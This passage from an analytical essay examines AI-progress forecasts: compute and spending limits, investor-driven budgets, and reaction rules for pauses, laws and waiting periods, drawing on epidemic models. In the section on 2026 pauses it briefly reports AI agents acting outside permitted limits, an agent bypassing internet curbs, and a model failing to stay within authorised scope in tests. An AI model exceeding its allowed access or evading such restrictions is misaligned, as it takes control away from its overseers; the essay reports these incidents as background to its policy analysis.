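So the trend must slow within ten years or so unless AI greatly raises world output. It could slow much sooner, because chip factories, power stations and data centres take years to build, and local opposition has already stopped some data centres.

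Cunningham and colleagues mention two papers on this limit. *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) discusses how the size of the economy may restrict further growth in training compute. Halperin argues in a forthcoming paper that productivity may grow too slowly to support continued increases in AI research spending, so that "we 'run out of GDP'".

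A limit on spending would slow AI progress without stopping it, because chips would still improve. Suppose a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year. If spending rises 77% in a year, developers can buy 2.5 times as much computing power as the year before. If spending rises only 3%, they can buy 1.44 times as much, which is 60% slower growth on a logarithmic scale.

Algorithmic progress would slow too. If research effort grows as fast as computing power and returns to research are constant, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency eventually falls in the same proportion as that of computing power. A capability measure that doubled every four months because of growth in both would then double every ten months. AI labour could make up for part of the loss if the same chips ran much better AI researchers.

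The loss would be greater if many new algorithms work well only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect until T also increases. Studies find faster algorithmic progress at large scales, but Cunningham and colleagues note that this may be because researchers expected more compute and designed their algorithms for it. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for algorithms that suit the chips they have.

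### Spending and revenue so far

Investment has responded strongly to AI progress, but far less strongly than in GATE. The four companies spent $410 billion in 2025, some of it on projects unrelated to AI. GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI, about 60 times as much. The $410 billion leaves out other companies' AI spending, but that could hardly close such a large gap. If spending grew 77% a year, it would reach 10% of world output around 2031, whereas with GATE's default settings it exceeds that level in the first year. Real investors seem to wait for results before they commit more money.

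The increase is still large enough to show up in national statistics. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports in a June 2026 headline that the AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP. During 2026, Amazon raised its spending plan for the year to about $220 billion and Alphabet raised its to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to Fortune and SiliconANGLE. The four companies' final total may therefore exceed $725 billion.

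Developers' revenue has grown even faster than this spending, but from a much lower level. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* gives the company's annualised revenue as $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Figures for 2026 are less certain:

- **OpenAI:** nearly $70 billion in September, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. The company has not confirmed this.
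- **Anthropic:** more than $65 billion at the end of July, according to one unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*.

Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, so it exceeds what a fast-growing company earns in that year. Even if both reports are correct, the two companies' combined annualised revenue is less than a fifth of what the four technology companies planned to spend in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because the four also earn money from AI and use their data centres for other services.

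Revenue may also understate how useful AI is. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments which suggest that chatbots are worth much more to their users than developers earn from them. That value counts towards AI's benefits, but only the part that developers collect can pay for more chips. However, nine in ten executives in the survey said that AI had not yet affected their firms' productivity or employment. Unless that changes, some business customers may stop increasing their spending.

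### Budgets that depend on expectations

Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers' budgets come largely from investors who expect future profits, and less from current revenue. Capability therefore affects funding through investors' beliefs about later capability. A new model can attract money by making further progress look more likely, even if it earns little itself.

In an invented example, a developer will be worth $4 trillion if AI learns to do most office work and $200 billion if it does not. If investors put the chance of success at 10%, they value the developer at $580 billion. If a promising model raises their estimate to 30%, the value rises to $1.34 trillion. If the developer can raise 3% of its value from investors each year, that funding grows from $17 billion to $40 billion a year, although its revenue has not changed.

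The same process works in reverse. If a few disappointing models bring the chance back to 10%, the budget falls by more than half, although the newest models are still better than any before them. Funding first grows faster than capability, then falls while capability is still rising. A forecasting model that ties spending to current capability cannot produce that result.

OpenAI's valuation appears to depend heavily on expected growth. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. If the report and the unconfirmed revenue figure are both right, the valuation would be 20 times annualised revenue. A change in expected growth could therefore affect how much OpenAI can raise well before it affects sales.

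Pessimistic expectations, like optimistic ones, can be self-fulfilling. If enough investors lose confidence at the same time, developers have to cancel training runs and progress slows, which seems to confirm the investors' doubts.

AI progress would continue for a time after investors withdrew money, because developers would keep their existing chips and better software would make those chips more useful. Suppose a quarter of the chips wear out or become obsolete each year and nobody replaces them. If algorithmic efficiency still triples each year, effective compute grows to 2.25 times its previous level. If research budgets also shrink and efficiency rises only 1.5-fold, effective compute grows by 12.5%. A forecaster might therefore see little change in new models at first, with most of the slowdown coming later.

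Cunningham and colleagues would like to know how the cost of raising money responds to AI capabilities. Data on this would show how much new funding follows a better model, but most of the data would come from years when investors were becoming more confident, so the effect of a serious disappointment would remain hard to estimate.

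## How governments and developers respond, and how forecasts treat it

Customers and investors respond to better AI by spending money on it, while governments and developers can respond with restrictions, pauses or subsidies. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training for safety reasons in the second half of 2026, so forecasts that treat policy as fixed leave out a change that has already begun.

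### How forecasts handle policy

The simplest forecasts leave policy out, which amounts to assuming it won't change. That may be good enough for the next few months, but it would miss a slowdown caused by new policy.

Other forecasters make their forecasts conditional. Kwa's applies unless AI progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The AI Futures Project's dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which the group considers more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. Such conditions let forecasters concentrate on technology, but the resulting dates are not predictions of when a milestone will actually arrive.

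A third option is to split the future into scenarios. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the leading developer races on and one in which it slows down. Scenarios can show what a decision would change, but not how likely that decision is. Forecasters can also explore scenarios with a quantitative model. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Model has explicitly simulated the leading developer's training run. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this makes it possible to predict the effect of policies that reduce the available computing power. The user still chooses when the cut happens, so policy remains an input to the model.

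Policy is endogenous to a model only if the model has a reaction rule, an equation that makes restrictions depend on capability, incidents or something else in the model. Such a rule could be used to estimate whether a response is likely to come in time and how large it would be. Kwa's model, the AI Futures Model and GATE have no such rule. Cunningham and colleagues warn that political and regulatory constraints could slow deployment substantially, but their equations do not include these constraints.

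### Why people misread conditional forecasts

It is easy to repeat a forecast's date without its condition, so "probably in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development" soon becomes "probably in 2027". Journalists had already misread simpler forecasts. In January 2026, AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in news articles, such as implying that the group had been confident a milestone would be reached in 2027.

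The AI Futures Project admits that its supplementary materials used to imply that it had allowed for non-technical slowdowns. In fact, its members had not thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed that there would be none.

A conditional forecast, which assumes no intervention, can be much higher than a plain forecast, which allows for it. Suppose the technology is equally likely to turn out easy or hard. Without intervention, AI is certain to reach some milestone by 2028 if the technology is easy and has a 40% chance if it is hard, so the conditional forecast is 70%. If, in both cases, there is a 40% chance that governments or developers slow AI enough to push the milestone past 2028, the plain forecast is 0.6 × 70%, or 42%.

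But people are more likely to intervene when AI is advancing quickly. If the chance of a slowdown is 70% in the easy case and 10% in the hard case, it is still 40% overall, but the plain forecast falls to 33%. To work out the plain forecast, a reader therefore needs not only the conditional forecast and the overall chance of a slowdown, but also a reaction rule, which describes how strongly intervention depends on progress.

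The condition attached to the AI Futures Project's November forecast had arguably failed before the forecast was published. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August and September, and according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic disclosed in a share prospectus filed on 26 October that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month. Strictly, nobody can now grade the forecast as right or wrong, but these delays add up to weeks and could not explain a milestone that arrives years late.

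Lifland also wants the condition to fail, because his forecast, like the population forecast of 1960, describes a future he is trying to prevent. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

### How epidemic models include behaviour

Epidemiologists have more experience with reaction rules, because people avoid each other when a disease becomes frightening. In the simplest epidemic models, people mix at the same rate throughout. Infections rise until so many people are immune that the disease runs out of new hosts, and they then fall about as quickly. A basic reaction rule changes this:

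R = R₀ × S / (1 + D/D₀)

R is the number of people each infected person infects, and R₀ is its value at the start. S is the share of the population still susceptible, and D is the number of deaths per day. D₀ is the number of daily deaths at which people become cautious enough to halve transmission.

Consider as an example a population of 10 million, with R₀ at 2.5 and D₀ at 50, in which people are infectious for six days and 1% of them then die. If people don't react to deaths, 23% of the population is infected at the peak, when about 3,900 people die each day. If they do react, the epidemic stops growing when R reaches 1, at 75 deaths a day. People become more careful when deaths rise above that level, and when deaths fall below it they mix more and infections rise again. Deaths therefore decline only slowly as immunity builds up, to about 66 a day after 100 days.

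*Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks and toward plateaus, shoulders, and oscillations* (Weitz, Park and colleagues, 2020) tests a model of this kind against COVID-19 deaths in US states. In most places, deaths fell much more slowly after the peak than they had risen before it, as the model predicts.

The model fitted data on people's movements less well. It implies that people should have been most cautious when deaths peaked, but they usually began to go out more before then. Weitz and colleagues could reconcile the two kinds of data by adding fatigue and lasting changes in behaviour to the model. The slow decline in deaths was therefore evidence that people reacted in some way, but it was not enough to identify the rule they followed. A forecaster who fitted a reaction rule to AI capability scores alone could likewise choose the wrong rule.

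### A reaction rule for AI

Restrictions during an epidemic reduce the deaths that prompted them. Whether a pause in AI development also reduces what prompted it depends on what people are reacting to, because a pause does not make existing models less capable.

Suppose first that they react to capability itself. Let Q be capability on a scale such as METR's time horizon, and let g be its growth rate when nobody intervenes. H is the level at which the response has halved that growth rate:

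dQ/dt = g·Q / (1 + Q/H)

The table starts with Q at 1 and assumes that capability would double every four months without a response.

| Years from the start | Q with no response | Q if H = 8 | Q if H = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 64 | 13.5 | 40 |
| 3 | 512 | 25 | 118 |

When Q is far above H, the response cancels the exponential growth, and capability rises by a roughly constant amount each year. Raising H tenfold makes capability almost five times as high after three years, but nobody has measured anything like H for real governments.

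Suppose developers respond to incidents by pausing to fix their safeguards. Progress then alternates between fast growth and pauses, and its average pace depends on how often incidents occur and how long the repairs take. More capable AI could cause more incidents, but it could also help fix the safeguards, so it is uncertain whether the average pace would rise or fall as AI becomes more capable.

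### Pauses, laws and agreements in 2026

Most of the pauses at OpenAI fit the second pattern. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its AI agents acted outside their permitted limits, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood that month to a motor race under a caution flag, although the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

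A second pause followed a security incident on 20 September (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It lasted less than two weeks, with training resuming on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. Shelving a release affects customers and revenue immediately, but it may do little to slow research if the developer keeps using the model internally.

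In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. This was Anthropic's largest delay, and it did not follow an incident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the decision proactive. Dozens of technical staff also moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

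A six-week delay is short compared with the uncertainty in any forecast. If capability doubles every four months, a single such delay leaves it 21% below the earlier trend, and growth then returns to its normal rate. The delayed model would not have come out until 2027 even without the delay, so models released in late 2026 can't be used to measure the effect.

Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The blog still argues Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on 9 November.

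Governments have mostly asked for information and safeguards instead of slower progress. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of frontier models, in December 2025. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes as voluntary.

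The local opposition that stopped some US data-centre projects has arguably placed a more direct limit on AI's inputs than any of these measures.

### Responses that speed AI up

There was also evidence in the other direction that year. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the EU postponed some of its rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected calls to hold AI back.

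Rivalry between developers makes part of the policy loop reinforcing. If one developer releases a better model, its competitors have a reason to hurry, and their progress then puts pressure on the first developer. Anthropic hopes to lead the industry towards better safety practices by staying at the frontier, but thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this encourages other companies to race as well.

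Amodei accepts that there is a race and rejects halting AI development entirely, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The same fear could lead a government to subsidise AI when progress speeds up, so a forecasting model's rule for how governments react must allow them to speed up development as well as slow it down.

Rivalry also limits how long anyone can pause alone. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead, and a second would use up the rest unless competitors slowed down too.

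Competition between countries may limit a national slowdown less than it appears to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from US models and methods. If US companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy, so they slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could restrict its developers' computing power or research methods and lose only part of its lead.

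That conclusion depends on Chinese developers continuing to rely on US work. If they invested more in their own research because new US models had stopped appearing, the US lead would shrink faster. ChinaTalk's estimates cover Chinese AI development while US companies were advancing quickly, and a slowdown would change those conditions.

Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the US lead, so he believes an international agreement is necessary. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan that calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. An agreement like this would remove one of the main reasons to race, but only if each side could check that the other was complying.

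### The effect of delay

A response that would have been strong enough when proposed may be too weak by the time it takes effect. If a government needs T months to respond and capability doubles every d months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in the meantime.

| Time needed to respond | Growth if capability doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
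| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |

METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, a law that takes a year to come into effect will apply to AI systems that can do tasks eight times as long as the ones legislators had in mind. If progress accelerates during the year, so that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the time horizon will grow about 17-fold instead.

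Real laws take at least this long. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), a little over a year after the governor signed it. The EU allowed two years between the start of its AI Act and the first possible fines for providers of general-purpose models. Neither interval includes the time legislators spent drafting and debating the laws.

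Developers can act much faster. OpenAI had paused training by 25 September, five days after the incident that prompted the pause. So the quickest responses come from the companies that lose revenue and competitive position by pausing. Lotz reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged this competitive disadvantage.

Legislators can shorten the delay by deciding in advance what will trigger a response. Chan and colleagues recommend this because they expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking. The remaining delay is the time it takes to notice that the trigger has been met. Deciding in advance helps only if regulators can observe the trigger, so Chan and colleagues also want developers to report how much of their research AI has automated.

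#### Waiting periods between models

Amodei proposes an automatic response of this type. Diario TI reports that under his plan, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. Until such a law exists, Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment.

A waiting period lengthens the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the research loop takes. If each cycle takes 90 days and brings the same proportional gain, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days and slows growth by about 13%. A wait of 60 to 90 days slows growth by 40% to 50%. These are upper limits, since researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

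Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that once AI can improve itself, it needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days after each would add only 84 days in total.

However, a fixed wait has more effect as research speeds up. If AI shortened each cycle from 90 days to 14, the same 14-day wait would halve the speed of progress instead of reducing it by 13%. The loop could never complete a cycle in less than two weeks, which rules out the infinite progress in Ord's theorem. That is reassuring only if Anthropic keeps to the rule when waiting puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety work, and its competitors have not promised to follow a similar rule.

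### Whether a few events can support a reaction rule

A forecaster needs many cases in which people did or did not respond to AI progress to estimate a reaction rule. Weitz and colleagues had daily death counts from dozens of states. For AI, there are only a handful of pauses at two companies within about four months, and a few laws that probably haven't had much effect yet.

Suppose four of five serious incidents had led to pauses. A standard 95% confidence interval for the chance that the next incident leads to a pause would run from 28% to over 99%. Even this wide range assumes the five cases are independent, and the actual pauses were not, because each company knew what the other had done and both faced the same political pressure.

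The few known cases also don't suggest a single rule. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents and lasted about two weeks or less. Anthropic's delay, the longest of the year, was not a response to an incident, so a rule based only on incidents would have missed it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which may have affected both its decision and how it described it. Other developers may have had incidents and done nothing, and outsiders would probably not know.

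The rule may also change. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. A relationship estimated under one government may not hold under the next, which is an example of the Lucas critique.

Forecasters could model a government's response more easily from a written law than from its past behaviour. Amodei wants regulators to block the training or release of AI models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He proposes no specific thresholds, but if a legislature adopted some, forecasters could include the published rule in their forecasts. They would then have to estimate only whether the government would enforce it and how companies would adapt.

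Until then, a forecaster can run the same model with several reaction rules, including one in which rivalry speeds AI up, and publish the results with a probability for each. The probabilities would rest largely on judgement, but readers could see how much the forecast depends on politics and substitute their own probabilities as new laws pass or companies resume training.
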